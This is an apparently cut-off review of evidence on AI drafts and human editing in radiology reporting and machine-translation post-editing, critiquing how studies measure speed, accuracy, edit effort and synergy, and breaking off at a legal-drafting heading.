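Most studies use peer review, in which another radiologist looks at the same images and judges the report. RADPEER, a program of the American College of Radiology, gives reviewers a common scale. A score of 1 means the reviewer agrees with the report, 2 means the first radiologist made an understandable mistake, and 3 means the mistake is one that radiologists should avoid most of the time. For a 2 or 3, the reviewer also notes whether the mistake is likely to be clinically significant, meaning that it matters for the patient's care.

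Researchers often adapt the scale. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, used a five-point version:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Complete agreement |
| 4 | Understandable miss, not clinically significant |
| 3 | Understandable miss, clinically significant |
| 2 | Other discrepancy, not clinically significant |
| 1 | Other discrepancy, clinically significant |

This order mixes harm with blame. A radiologist who overlooks a very faint tumor can score 3, while one who makes a careless but harmless mistake scores 2. The first error is worse for the patient, so an average on this scale doesn't measure harm.

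The Chicago researchers avoided this problem with a four-point scale that does not factor in blame. A report scores 4 if the reviewer agrees with everything, 3 if the reviewer disagrees only with noncritical findings, 2 if the reviewer disagrees with critical ones, and 1 if most of the report is wrong. A finding is critical if getting it wrong would change the patient's immediate treatment.

In a study described in a Radiological Society of North America press release, a chest radiologist graded missed findings as critical, clinically significant or clinically insignificant. The grader did not know whether the AI or a radiologist had missed each finding.

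A report can anchor even a blinded reviewer, so a 97% agreement rate doesn't mean the reviewer would have written the same report in 97% of cases. Comparing two groups of reports is safer, as long as reviewers are equally lenient with both.

Reading time seems easier to measure, but studies define it differently. Some measure it from when the radiologist opens the image, while others measure from the first keystroke to the last, which leaves out any time spent looking at the image before typing.

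### AI drafts in routine use

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they started using the drafts. The average reporting time fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Fellow radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no clear change over the same period, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the drop.

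However, the radiologists had to select the template that contained the draft, and nobody assigned X-rays to the two conditions at random. If they used drafts mainly for easy cases, or abandoned drafts that looked wrong, some of the saving would come from the choice of cases.

Other radiologists rated the quality of 800 of the reports without knowing which half had started as AI drafts. Clinical accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.41). However, the reviewers agreed unanimously on only 61% of the reports, which weakens the evidence for equal accuracy because inconsistent scoring makes real differences harder to detect.

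The researchers also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists attach to a report after signing it. They found 17 among the reports with AI drafts (0.14%) and 16 among the others (0.13%). With so few addenda, the true rate could have roughly halved or doubled without the study detecting it. The count also leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

The reviewers scored only the signed reports, even though the server had stored the unedited drafts, so the study gives no correction rate or damage rate. The median amount of editing by radiologists was 31% of the draft's word count for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays. These edits may have removed serious errors or just replaced the AI's phrasing.

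The study also provides some evidence of the drafts' accuracy. The researchers searched the text of 97,651 drafts for unexpected cases of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, that needed urgent attention. Radiologists had reported 33 such cases and alerted the patients' doctors. The system flagged 24 of them (73%). For the other nine, the drafts said there was no significant pneumothorax. Radiologists had described eight of these nine as small, suspected or uncertain.

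The AI was graded against the radiologists' signed reports, so if it found a pneumothorax the radiologist had missed, that would have counted as an error. The flags might still have helped some patients. One patient was sent home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and the hospital called them back six hours later. The system had identified the case, but it was running as a test and did not alert anyone.

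### Junior radiologists with and without drafts

In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals, each with one to three years of experience, to write reports with or without AI drafts. The drafts came from Janus-Pro-CXR, a small model based on one by the Chinese company DeepSeek. One radiologist from each group reported on each of 296 patients. Five radiologists with more experience then scored the reports.

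| | Without draft | With draft | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report quality (1–5) | 4.12 | 4.36 | +0.25 |
| Agreement score (1–5) | 4.14 | 4.30 | +0.16 |
| Reading time | 147.6 s | 120.6 s | −27.0 s (18.3%) |

Assisted reports scored about 6% higher for quality than unassisted ones, but the experts did not consistently prefer them. Most of the five experts preferred the assisted report for 54.3% of the 296 patients. The 95% interval runs from about 49% to 60%, so the preference could be an even split. This is probably because the drafts mainly prevented very poor reports. Quality scores varied less with drafts (a standard deviation of 0.50, compared with 0.80 without), and removing a few very low scores raises the average without changing which report the experts prefer in most cases.

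The researchers' 95% interval for the quality difference, 0.22 to 0.28, is probably too narrow. Their analysis pairs the two reports on each patient but doesn't account for differences between the radiologists. With only 10 radiologists in each group, one group could have been better by chance.

The answer key may also have favored the assisted group. The experts judged reports against the version the hospital issued, which a senior radiologist had finalized after reviewing both junior radiologists' reports. An AI draft could therefore have influenced the key through the junior radiologist who used it.

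An example in the 2025 preprint shows how this could happen. (The preprint describes six radiologists and 297 patients, and reports almost the same scores.) The unassisted radiologist described the lungs as clear. The AI draft listed bronchitis and a tortuous, calcified aorta, and the assisted radiologist kept the draft's conclusions word for word. The senior radiologist's final report included the bronchitis and the tortuous aorta, but not the calcification. The researchers present this as an improvement, and it may well be one, but the senior radiologist could have seen the bronchitis independently or been persuaded by the assisted report.

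The drafts also made the junior radiologists diagnose pneumonia more often, in 52.4% of patients compared with 36.1% without them, although both groups saw the same patients. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave the radiologists the confidence to turn a vague observation into a definite diagnosis, but this doesn't necessarily make the diagnoses more accurate. In the preprint, the rates were 55.2% with drafts and 36.4% without, and the table of patient characteristics lists pneumonia in 43.4% of patients. If the 43.4% comes from the signed reports, the radiologists diagnosed pneumonia too rarely without the AI and too often with it.

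In this study, the experts did compare the unedited drafts with the unassisted radiologists' reports, and most of them preferred the draft for only 30.4% of patients. The AI alone therefore did worse than the junior radiologists alone, and junior radiologists working with the AI did better than those working without it. This looks like synergy, though the doubts about the answer key and the two groups still apply.

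The study didn't compare the reports that patients received. A senior radiologist revised every junior report, and might have caught the errors that the drafts prevented even if the drafts hadn't been used. Each patient had only one final report, based on the work of both groups, so the study can't show whether the drafts improved it.

### Suggestions that appear while the radiologist types

*Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that uses an AI model called RaDialog to suggest the next words of the report in gray text. The radiologist presses Tab to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. Three radiologists reported on the same 50 chest X-rays twice, once with the suggestions and once without.

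| | Writing time without AI | Writing time with AI | Change | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 72.0 s | 52.4 s | −27.2% | 68% |
| Radiologist 2 | 142.6 s | 126.7 s | −11.1% | 66% |
| Radiologist 3 | 133.9 s | 146.5 s | +9.4% | 41% |
| Average | 114.3 s | 105.4 s | −7.8% | 59% |

The average saving of 8.9 seconds was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Only the first radiologist had a statistically significant individual saving. The third radiologist accepted the fewest suggestions and took longer with the tool, perhaps because reading and rejecting suggestions takes time, though three people are too few to establish this. The third radiologist still rated the tool 4 out of 5 for improving writing speed.

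Pellegrini and colleagues also report that the tool reduced the time spent on complex reports by 18.3% (p < 0.001). But they classified a report as complex if it had taken a long time to write without AI. Some of those reports took long only because the radiologist was interrupted or tired, and would probably have gone faster the second time even without AI. The same effect would make the quick reports slower on average, and these did take 12.7% longer with AI, although that difference could be due to chance. Classifying the X-rays by their content avoids this problem. When the researchers did so in an exploratory analysis, the largest time saving was on X-rays with a single finding.

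Software, not radiologists, graded these reports by comparing them with the original reports on the same X-rays, which came from a public collection. The F1 score for the main findings was 0.37 with AI and 0.40 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Word overlap with the original reports was slightly higher with AI, perhaps only because the radiologists adopted phrases the AI had learned from other reports in the collection.

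The study has no AI-alone condition either. RaDialog can write complete reports, so the researchers could have scored its unedited reports on the same 50 X-rays.

### A vendor's preliminary results

The largest reported gain in accuracy comes from Aidoc's study of its own product, First Read, an investigational system that drafts reports on CT scans and chest X-rays. Aidoc released preliminary results in November 2026. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 cases without knowing which reports had involved the AI. They counted discrepancies that were likely to be clinically important, using a scale adapted from RADPEER.

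| | Without First Read | With First Read | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 4.4% | 2.4% | 2.0 points | 45% |
| Chest X-ray | 4.8% | 3.3% | 1.5 points | 31% |

The absolute reductions are more useful to a hospital than the relative ones, though they sound smaller. They amount to one fewer discrepancy for every 50 CT reports or 67 chest X-ray reports. That would still be a substantial benefit for a department that reads hundreds of scans a day.

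How much of the reduction is due to First Read depends on how cases were chosen to be read with it. If more careful radiologists used it more often, their reports would have contained fewer discrepancies even without it. An independent trial that assigned cases at random would remove this doubt. Testing for synergy would also require scoring First Read's unedited drafts.

In June 2026, Aidoc (2026) announced that the FDA had granted First Read a Breakthrough Device Designation for drafting chest X-ray reports. The designation is meant to speed the development and review of promising devices. It is not an approval and does not mean the FDA has found the system safe and effective.

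### How radiologists combine an AI's opinion with their own

Accurate AI predictions do not always help radiologists. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023) showed this in an experiment in which professional radiologists estimated the probability of various abnormalities in chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history.

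The clinical history improved the radiologists' estimates. The AI's predictions did not improve them on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions improved estimates when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction less weight, relative to their own reading, than an ideal decision-maker would. The radiologists also showed correlation neglect: they treated the prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both were based on the same image.

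An invented example shows how these errors interact. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by 4. The AI also reports probable pneumonia, which by itself would multiply the odds by 4 too. The radiologist ignores any overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, but gives the AI's prediction only half its proper weight. Because weights apply to the logarithm of the odds, the radiologist multiplies by the square root of 4, which is 2, instead of by 4.

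| What the AI's prediction is based on | Correct odds | Correct probability | Radiologist's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something the radiologist overlooked | 1 × 4 × 4 to 9 | 64% | 47% |
| Mostly the same shadow | 1 × 4 × 1.5 to 9 | 40% | 47% |

The radiologist ends up at 47% whether the AI has found something new or has mostly repeated what the radiologist already knew. This is too low in the first case and too high in the second, so telling the radiologist to trust the AI more would help in the first case but do harm in the second.

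Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases are best given to a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by the AI. This may not apply to drafts, because the radiologists in their experiment saw probabilities. A radiologist can ignore a probability, but the wording of a draft stays in the report unless someone changes it. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, for instance, radiologists often followed wrong suggestions.

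### Scoring a whole screening program

None of the four studies of drafts shows whether patients became healthier. In breast screening, the number of interval cancers is a useful measure that depends less on radiologists' opinions. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a woman's clear screening result but before her next screening. Some are cancers that the screening missed.

The Swedish MASAI trial used this measure to compare mammography screening with and without AI. In one group, an AI estimated each woman's risk from her mammogram. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas. In the other, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026.

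| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group had about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, a relative reduction of 12%. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial aimed to show that the AI-supported program was not appreciably worse, and it succeeded. The program also needed 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

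Sensitivity is the number of cancers found by screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which for the AI group is 338/(338 + 82). It was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, mostly because screening found 76 more cancers, while there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers may have been growing so slowly that they would not have caused symptoms for years, if ever. Reporting only sensitivity would therefore make the benefit look more certain than it is.

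MASAI tested the whole program, so it can't separate the effect of the AI's marks from the effect of sorting the mammograms. Neither group in the trial relied on the AI alone. Sossavi and colleagues' double-reading experiment was better suited to studying how radiologists respond to an AI's reading, but it could not follow a screening population over time.

### What radiology shows about augmentation and synergy

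Most research on AI-written reports doesn't measure safety or how much work the reports take to edit. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 studies published up to May 2026, mainly in radiology. Only 36 reported any clinically relevant outcome, such as expert ratings, errors or reading time. Many of the 101 studies relied on automatic scores for how closely the AI's text resembled a reference report, but these scores don't show whether the AI missed a tumor.

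Huang, Zhu and Ni reviewed 101 studies and based their summary of the evidence on the 21 with the most interpretable results. Eleven of the 21 measured workflow burden, such as reading time or the amount of editing, and six measured safety outcomes, such as serious errors and omissions. The reviewers judged none of the 101 studies to be at low risk of bias.

Editing a draft can take more work than it saves. In one study from the review, radiologists edited impressions, the sections of reports that state the conclusions. They spent an average of 18.3 seconds and changed 12.3 words on each AI-written impression, compared with 12.2 seconds and 5.7 changes on each radiologist-written one.

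The review also shows why there is so little evidence on synergy. The AI wrote reports by itself in 66 of the 101 studies, and people used its text while drafting in only 15. In one of the 66, a large chest X-ray study, readers accepted 70.5% of the AI's reports and 73.3% of the radiologists'. They found missed abnormalities in 18.5% of the AI's reports and 17.8% of the radiologists', and false alarms in 11.3% and 9.7%. The AI and the radiologists were so close in accuracy that they could gain a lot from working together if they made different errors, but testing this would require scoring the edited drafts.

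The evidence for augmentation is better, especially for speed. Drafts saved 27 to 29 seconds per X-ray in Chicago and China, although Pellegrini and colleagues' results suggest that some radiologists may not benefit. The Chinese study also gives moderate evidence that drafts improve junior radiologists' reports before a senior revises them. It's less clear whether drafts make experienced radiologists more accurate. The Chicago reviewers found no significant difference, and Aidoc's more favorable results need independent confirmation.

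Of the three journal studies of drafts, only Bai and colleagues' compared the radiologists alone, the AI alone and the two together. Its apparent synergy fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that synergy is more likely when the human is the stronger party. But we can't infer much from a weak AI about what will happen when the drafts are as good as the radiologists' own reports. Editing could then add more errors than it removes. The Chicago hospitals already have the unedited drafts, so they could test this just by having reviewers score the drafts alongside the signed reports.

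## Post-editing of machine translation

Post-editing means correcting a machine translation to produce a finished one. Translation agencies were paying people to do this long before hospitals used AI to draft reports. Many agencies used software that splits a document into segments, usually sentences, and stores each source segment with the machine's draft and the translator's corrected version. *LangMark* (2025) is a public collection of 206,983 of these three-part records, taken from one software company's marketing documents.

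Translations are also easier to check than most documents, which makes large evaluations practical. A grader who reads both languages needs only the source text to check a translation, whereas one looking for omissions in a discharge letter needs the patient's whole record. In the 2026 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, annotators marked 561,481 errors in translations from 48 entrants, according to *In the Blind* (2026).

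Post-editors usually work to one of two standards. In light post-editing, they fix only what would mislead or confuse the reader, which may be enough for an internal email. In full post-editing, they aim for a text as good as a professional's own translation. Graders need to know which standard applied, because only full post-editing requires rewording a clumsy but clear sentence.

The translators for *LangMark* did full post-editing of machine drafts. They had to follow the client's rules on style and terminology, but were supposed to correct the drafts rather than rewrite them. Many drafts translated the words correctly but didn't fit the context. One translated a business "pitch" into German as the word for tar.

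### Time, keystrokes and mental effort

Translation researchers distinguish three kinds of effort, following work by Krings in 2001. Temporal effort is the time the editing takes. Technical effort is the typing, deleting and moving of text, which software can measure by counting keystrokes. Cognitive effort is the thinking involved, which nobody can observe directly, so researchers infer it from signs such as pauses.

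A translator who spends two minutes looking up a drug name and then leaves it unchanged has used time and mental effort but no keystrokes. Someone who rewrites a sentence out of habit may use many keystrokes but little time or mental effort.

Studies of new tools often report time first. In *CHORUS*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which seven AI agents each suggest edits for one aspect of quality, such as terminology or style. Thirty licensed English–Chinese translators finished 33.8% faster with it than with an ordinary AI chatbot. Translation quality also improved, but it was measured only with automatic scores. Both conditions used AI, so the 33.8% does not measure the time saved compared with translating without AI.

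### Edits per word

The standard measure of technical effort is the human-targeted translation edit rate, or HTER:

HTER = number of edits / number of words in the post-edited text

The number of edits is the edit distance in words, except that moving a phrase counts as a single edit. Software looks for the smallest number of edits that would turn the draft into the final version, so words the translator typed and then deleted don't count.

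Suppose the source says that a patient must not take more than two tablets a day, and the machine produces this draft:

*The patient must take more than two tablets a day and should return to the clinic if the fever continues.*

The translator inserts "not", deletes the "the" before "fever" and replaces "continues" with "persists". The final version has 20 words, so the HTER is 3/20, or 0.15. Other translators might have made only some of these edits.

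| Edits made | Words in final version | HTER | Overdose instruction corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 20 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Only the two changes of wording | 19 | 0.11 | No |
| Only "not" | 21 | 0.05 | Yes |
| None | 20 | 0 | No |

A low HTER can result from a good draft or a careless editor. A translator who fixes the one dangerous error gets a lower HTER than one who misses it but makes more edits to tidy the wording. This is a general problem with edit distance, which doesn't account for how important each edit is.

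HTER can also mislead people who use it to compare translation systems. The *LangMark* company's own system had a rate of about 0.15 in Italian and 0.31 in German. Comparing drafts from DeepL, a commercial system, with the same German post-edits gave 0.43. But the translators had made those post-edits by correcting the company system's drafts, which gave it the same unfair advantage as the old system at Amazon's translation service. The company's system may well also have been better, since it had been trained on similar documents.

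### Marking errors by type and severity

To find out whether the edits improved the translation, someone has to look for errors. The most widely used scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. Annotators mark the exact words that are wrong, then give each error a severity and a type, such as mistranslation, omission, terminology or grammar.

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, used a scoring system of this kind. A neutral error, where a better translation exists but the text is not really wrong, costs 0 points. A minor error costs 1, a major error 5 and a critical error 25. One of their examples is a machine translation of a 147-word abstract, with 16 minor and 5 major errors:

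- Penalty: 16 × 1 + 5 × 5 = 41 points
- Penalty per 100 words: 41 / 147 × 100 = 27.9
- Quality score: 100 − 27.9 = 72.1

A single critical error would have lowered the score by another 17 points, to 55.1, so the score depends heavily on whether an annotator calls a mistake major or critical.

The WMT annotators in 2026 marked the wrong words and graded each error as minor or major, but did not record its type. This simpler method takes less work, but it can't show, for example, that editors correct grammar but miss terminology.

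### Researchers and translators editing scientific abstracts

Minder and colleagues used their scoring system to compare two groups of post-editors. Three systems, DeepL, Systran and eTranslation, translated English abstracts about natural language processing (NLP) into French. Sixteen NLP researchers and four people with a language background (called translators in the paper) corrected the drafts to the standard of a French journal, without knowing which system had produced each one.

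Annotators then examined the 24 drafts that both groups had edited. The drafts scored 61.7 on average, the translators' versions 77.9 and the researchers' versions 87.2.

| | NLP researchers | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Errors changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Errors left alone | 68 | 131 |
| **Correction rate** | **72%** | **54%** |
| Correct text made wrong | 33 | 26 |
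| Correct text changed to something else correct | 99 | 49 |
| **Errors in the final versions** | **131** | **190** |

Both groups removed far more errors than they introduced, with between seven and eight corrections for every new error. But they also made many edits that corrected nothing. About 24% of the researchers' changes and 16% of the translators' replaced correct text with other correct text. Some of these may have improved the style. Changing correct text was also risky, because a quarter of the researchers' changes to it and a third of the translators' made it wrong. (The damage rate is unknown, because the study does not count the correct passages that editors left alone.)

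The translators' HTER was 7–11%, depending on the system, compared with 14–24% for the researchers. These rates cover all 337 post-edited texts, including many that only one group edited. Better drafts are unlikely to explain the translators' lower HTER, because an automatic quality score, COMET, rated their drafts slightly lower than the researchers'. On the 24 shared drafts, the translators left almost twice as many errors uncorrected as the researchers did. Minder and colleagues suggest that the translators may have lacked the specialist knowledge to notice the errors, or that they were following the usual advice to make only necessary changes.

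The comparison between the groups is not a fair test of the two professions. The researchers were encouraged to edit abstracts of their own papers, so they knew what the text was supposed to mean. The four translators included students and professors, and in such a small group one careless person could change the result. All the critical errors that remained after editing were in a single text edited by one translator. The annotators also saw the source, the draft and the edited version together, so they knew which was which.

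DeepL's drafts scored highest before editing, but after editing, Systran's averaged 89.7 and DeepL's 84.5. With only 24 abstracts divided among three systems, this difference could easily be due to chance.

COMET scores reflected almost none of the value of the editing. They rose by less than one point in both groups, while the annotators' scores rose by 16 and 26 points. COMET was computed on more texts than the annotators rated, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

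The study had no translations from scratch, so it can't test for augmentation.

### Highlighting likely errors

If post-editors miss errors, software could highlight the words most likely to be wrong. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *QE4PE* with 42 professional translators. Twenty-four of them did the main task, correcting machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Others prepared the highlights or graded the results. The texts were medical abstracts and social media posts, translated by NLLB, an openly available model.

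The researchers first measured each translator's speed. They then randomly assigned fast, average and slow translators to four conditions, with three people per condition in each language:

- no highlights;
- highlights on words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed, as a best case;
- highlights from XCOMET, an AI trained on errors that people had marked;
- highlights on words about which the translation model itself was uncertain.

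Professional graders, also translators, marked errors in a random sample of 148 segments. The table gives the average number of errors per translator.

| | Italian, major | Italian, minor | Dutch, major | Dutch, minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited draft | 55 | 95 | 39 | 95 |
| No highlights | 19 | 79 | 24 | 77 |
| Earlier translators' changes | 6 | 38 | 32 | 88 |
| XCOMET | 28 | 71 | 30 | 104 |
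| Model's uncertainty | 42 | 77 | 18 | 66 |

Without highlights, editing reduced major errors by 65% in Italian and 38% in Dutch, but minor errors by less than 20% in both. These figures are net of any errors the translators introduced. In the Dutch XCOMET group, the final versions had more minor errors than the drafts, mainly because readability problems rose from 27 to 41, so these translators evidently made some sentences worse.

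The highlights had no consistent effect on quality. Translations made with highlights based on the model's uncertainty had the most major errors in Italian and the fewest in Dutch. Each condition had only three translators, so these differences may be due more to the translators than to the highlights.

Highlights did not reliably save time. When Sarti and colleagues compared the same people with and without highlights, two thirds of them were slower with highlights on medical texts, some taking twice as long, but two thirds were faster on social media posts. The researchers suggest that translators take time to check highlighted medical terms but can quickly fix highlighted style problems.

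The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors in the drafts, such as swapped numbers, wrong acronyms and a missing negation. Translators without highlights corrected 44% of them, and those with highlights corrected 60–63%. This is the best evidence for highlighting, but much of the difference comes from four wrong acronyms. Translators corrected about 4% of these without highlights and 29–46% with them. For the other nine errors, the rates were 61% without highlights and 70–74% with them.

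The highlights themselves may not have caused the improvement. The best-case highlights missed one of the wrong acronyms in both languages, yet 58% of the translators in that condition corrected it, while nobody without highlights did. Perhaps highlights made people more careful everywhere, or perhaps those six translators were better at acronyms.

Highlights could also draw attention away from errors they don't mark. One draft contained an invented addition that XCOMET did not highlight. All six translators who worked without highlights removed it, but only half of those who saw XCOMET's highlights did. A difference of three people is weak evidence, but readers of mammograms showed a similar pattern when the AI failed to flag a cancer.

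Most translators said the highlights had not influenced their editing, and some found them distracting. But the Italian translators with highlights changed 12–16% of the text, compared with 5% for those without. The Dutch translators with highlights changed less than those without (9–11% compared with 14%) and concentrated on the highlighted words.

### Is translation from scratch still the better baseline?

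Evaluators have traditionally treated a translation that a professional wrote from scratch as the correct answer, and scored machines by how closely they matched it. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) checked this assumption against WMT competitions in which annotators had marked errors in the human translations too. In 2022 and 2023, a human translation had the best score in five of six language pairs. In 2024, a machine beat the human translations in all three language pairs.

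| 2024 competition | Rank of the human translation |
|---|---|
| English–German (two human translations) | 6th and 9th of 19 |
| English–Spanish | 8th of 15 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 |

Across the three years, annotators found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair. These errors affect automatic scores that rely on human translations. When Kim and colleagues put wrong names into the human translations, none of the scores they tested detected the problem reliably, and the wrong names could reverse the ranking of two systems.

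These human translations were not necessarily the best that professionals can do. A second translator often revises important work, and vendors differ in quality. The machines' advantage also depends on what annotators look for. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that machine translations had become more accurate than the human version but were still clearly less fluent.

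If machines now make fewer errors than unaided translators, outperforming the machine alone is the harder test for post-editing. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) used an AI judge to rank the entries in the 2026 competition. Post-edited machine translation came first in four of the six language pairs that included it and second in the other two. Translations from scratch had an average rank of 13.3 in the seven pairs that included them, while the best AI systems averaged about 4.5 across all pairs. In Czech–German and Czech–Vietnamese, which had both kinds of human translation, the post-edited version came first and the one from scratch came fifteenth.

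This looks like synergy, because the post-edited translations scored higher than those people wrote from scratch and those from nearly all of the machines. But the scores came from GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. Kim and colleagues point out that it may have favored polished translations, or may just penalize translations less when they stay close to the structure of the source, as post-edited ones do. Human graders would be needed to settle the question.

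WMT has changed the reference translations it treats as correct. It describes those for the 2026 task as machine translations that people have post-edited, or that software has selected and reviewed (WMT, 2026). These may contain fewer errors than translations written from scratch, but using them to score machine translation risks the same bias as in the *LangMark* comparison.

### Whether people still improve the best drafts

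*LocQE* (2026) used a company's data to compare unedited machine translations with the final, human-edited versions. Annotators preferred the edited version 61% of the time, preferred the unedited one 14% of the time, and had no preference 25% of the time, so about one segment got worse for every four that improved. The data also included an AI's edits of the same translations. If the human editors worked from those, part of the improvement came from the AI.

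AI editors now compete seriously with human editors. In *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?*, Kim and Kim (2026) had three professional translators rank five Korean versions of each of 886 English segments, with 1 as the best. The AI editor was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| AI edit, with the whole document as context | 2.22 |
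| AI edit, one segment at a time | 2.39 |
| Human post-edit | 2.58 |
| Human translation from scratch | 3.32 |
| Unedited machine translation | 4.49 |

(The paper's text calls the last version "Human Translation", but its list of the five versions shows that it must be the machine's.)

The translators significantly preferred the AI edit with context to the human one by the paper's own statistical threshold, a difference of 0.19, although the paper describes the three edited versions as comparably strong. The human post-edits come from WMT24++, a public dataset whose post-editors revised human translations, so the ranking doesn't measure how much a person adds to a machine draft. Still, it shows that a cheap AI editor can raise a poor machine draft to roughly the level of a human translation revised by a second person.

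An AI editor may also change more than it needs to. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), the model DeepSeek-V3 revised about a quarter of the words in its own Czech and German translations. Its confidence in a word when first translating it did not predict whether it would change that word later. The paper interprets this as general polishing, unlike the way human post-editors supposedly find a problem and fix it. (Low confidence is not the same as an error, so this is indirect evidence.)

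Wang and Wu (2026), in *Diagnose, Then Repair*, tried to prevent needless rewriting by having one AI list the errors in a translation and allowing a second to fix only those. They then asked seven AI models whether the corrected German segments still contained errors. The models flagged between 5% and 32% of the same 4,031 segments, so the number of edits a text seems to need depends a lot on which model reviews it.

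Better drafts have so far led to better final versions. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, each with one of 13 language models or without one. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Lower-skilled translators gained four times as much as others. If translators checked good drafts less carefully, this did not cancel the benefit. The experiment can't show whether the same is true of the much stronger models of 2026.

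### Post-editese

Even when post-editors remove every error, the result may read differently from a translation written from scratch. Researchers use the word "translationese" for features that distinguish translated texts from texts originally written in the same language. Toral's *Post-editese* (2019) found these features to be stronger in post-edited texts than in translations from scratch. The post-edited texts had a simpler vocabulary, and their sentences were closer in length to typical sentences in the source language.

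A likely reason is that post-editors do what their instructions tell them to. If a sentence is correct but a little literal, someone who is supposed to make only necessary changes will leave it alone. A translator starting from a blank page might never have written it. Post-editese may therefore be a result of the brief as much as of anchoring. (The anchoring index would measure the draft's total influence, whatever the cause.)

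*Iterative Translation Refinement with Large Language Models* (2023) suggested that language models could avoid the problem by rewriting translations entirely. But *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that found translationese in language models' translations too, and traced it to biases from fine-tuning. An AI that rewrites a draft may therefore replace one set of machine-like patterns with another. Baumler and colleagues' study of wedding vows and letters showed that the effect also occurs outside translation.

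Whether post-editese makes a text worse is disputed. Toral feared that large amounts of post-edited text could eventually impoverish the target language and make it too much like the source language. Some professionals in Sarti and colleagues' study had similar complaints about their own work. One said that post-editing produces unnatural sentences, and another said that it makes wording more consistent but reduces creativity.

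Others in the same study valued that consistency, particularly for technical documents. A reader of a repair manual benefits when the same part has the same name on every page, even if the vocabulary is less varied. Toral's data included no technical texts, so the finding may matter most for novels, advertising and journalism. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* similarly argues that literary works and social media posts may benefit from putting fluency ahead of perfect accuracy.

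The number of different words in a translation and its average sentence length don't show how readers react to it. AI judges are also unreliable if they favor text that follows the source, as Kim and colleagues suspect theirs might. Professional translators who compare a translation with its source may be used to literal phrasing that would bother other people. A better test would randomly give readers who don't know the source language either a post-edited text or a translation from scratch, then measure how well they understand it and whether they want to keep reading. They would need whole chapters or articles, because slightly stiff phrasing that is easy to forgive in one sentence may become tiresome over 50 pages.

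## Legal drafting and legal review

Legal documents often have no single right version. One good lawyer may advise a client to settle and another to sue, and two sound contracts for the same deal may have almost no sentences in common. Comparing each document with a model answer would penalize lawyers for taking a different approach, so researchers usually ask experts to grade each document on its merits.

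The graders then have to decide how much style should count. Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, describes a trial in which researchers graded accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism. Three of these five mostly concern presentation. Two invented memos, scored from 1 to 5 on each, show how this can affect the result:

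| | Accuracy | Analysis | Organization | Clarity | Professionalism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Memo B (cites an invented case) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 19 |

Memo B scores higher, although a lawyer who relied on it in court could face a fine. If accuracy counts double, Memo A scores higher, 23 to 22.

Averages also hide rare errors. If one memo in 100 cites an invented case and loses 20 points out of 100 for it, the average grade falls by 0.2 points, which a normal-sized trial would not detect. Researchers therefore have to count invented citations separately, and they need many documents to find more than a few.

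### Trials with law students

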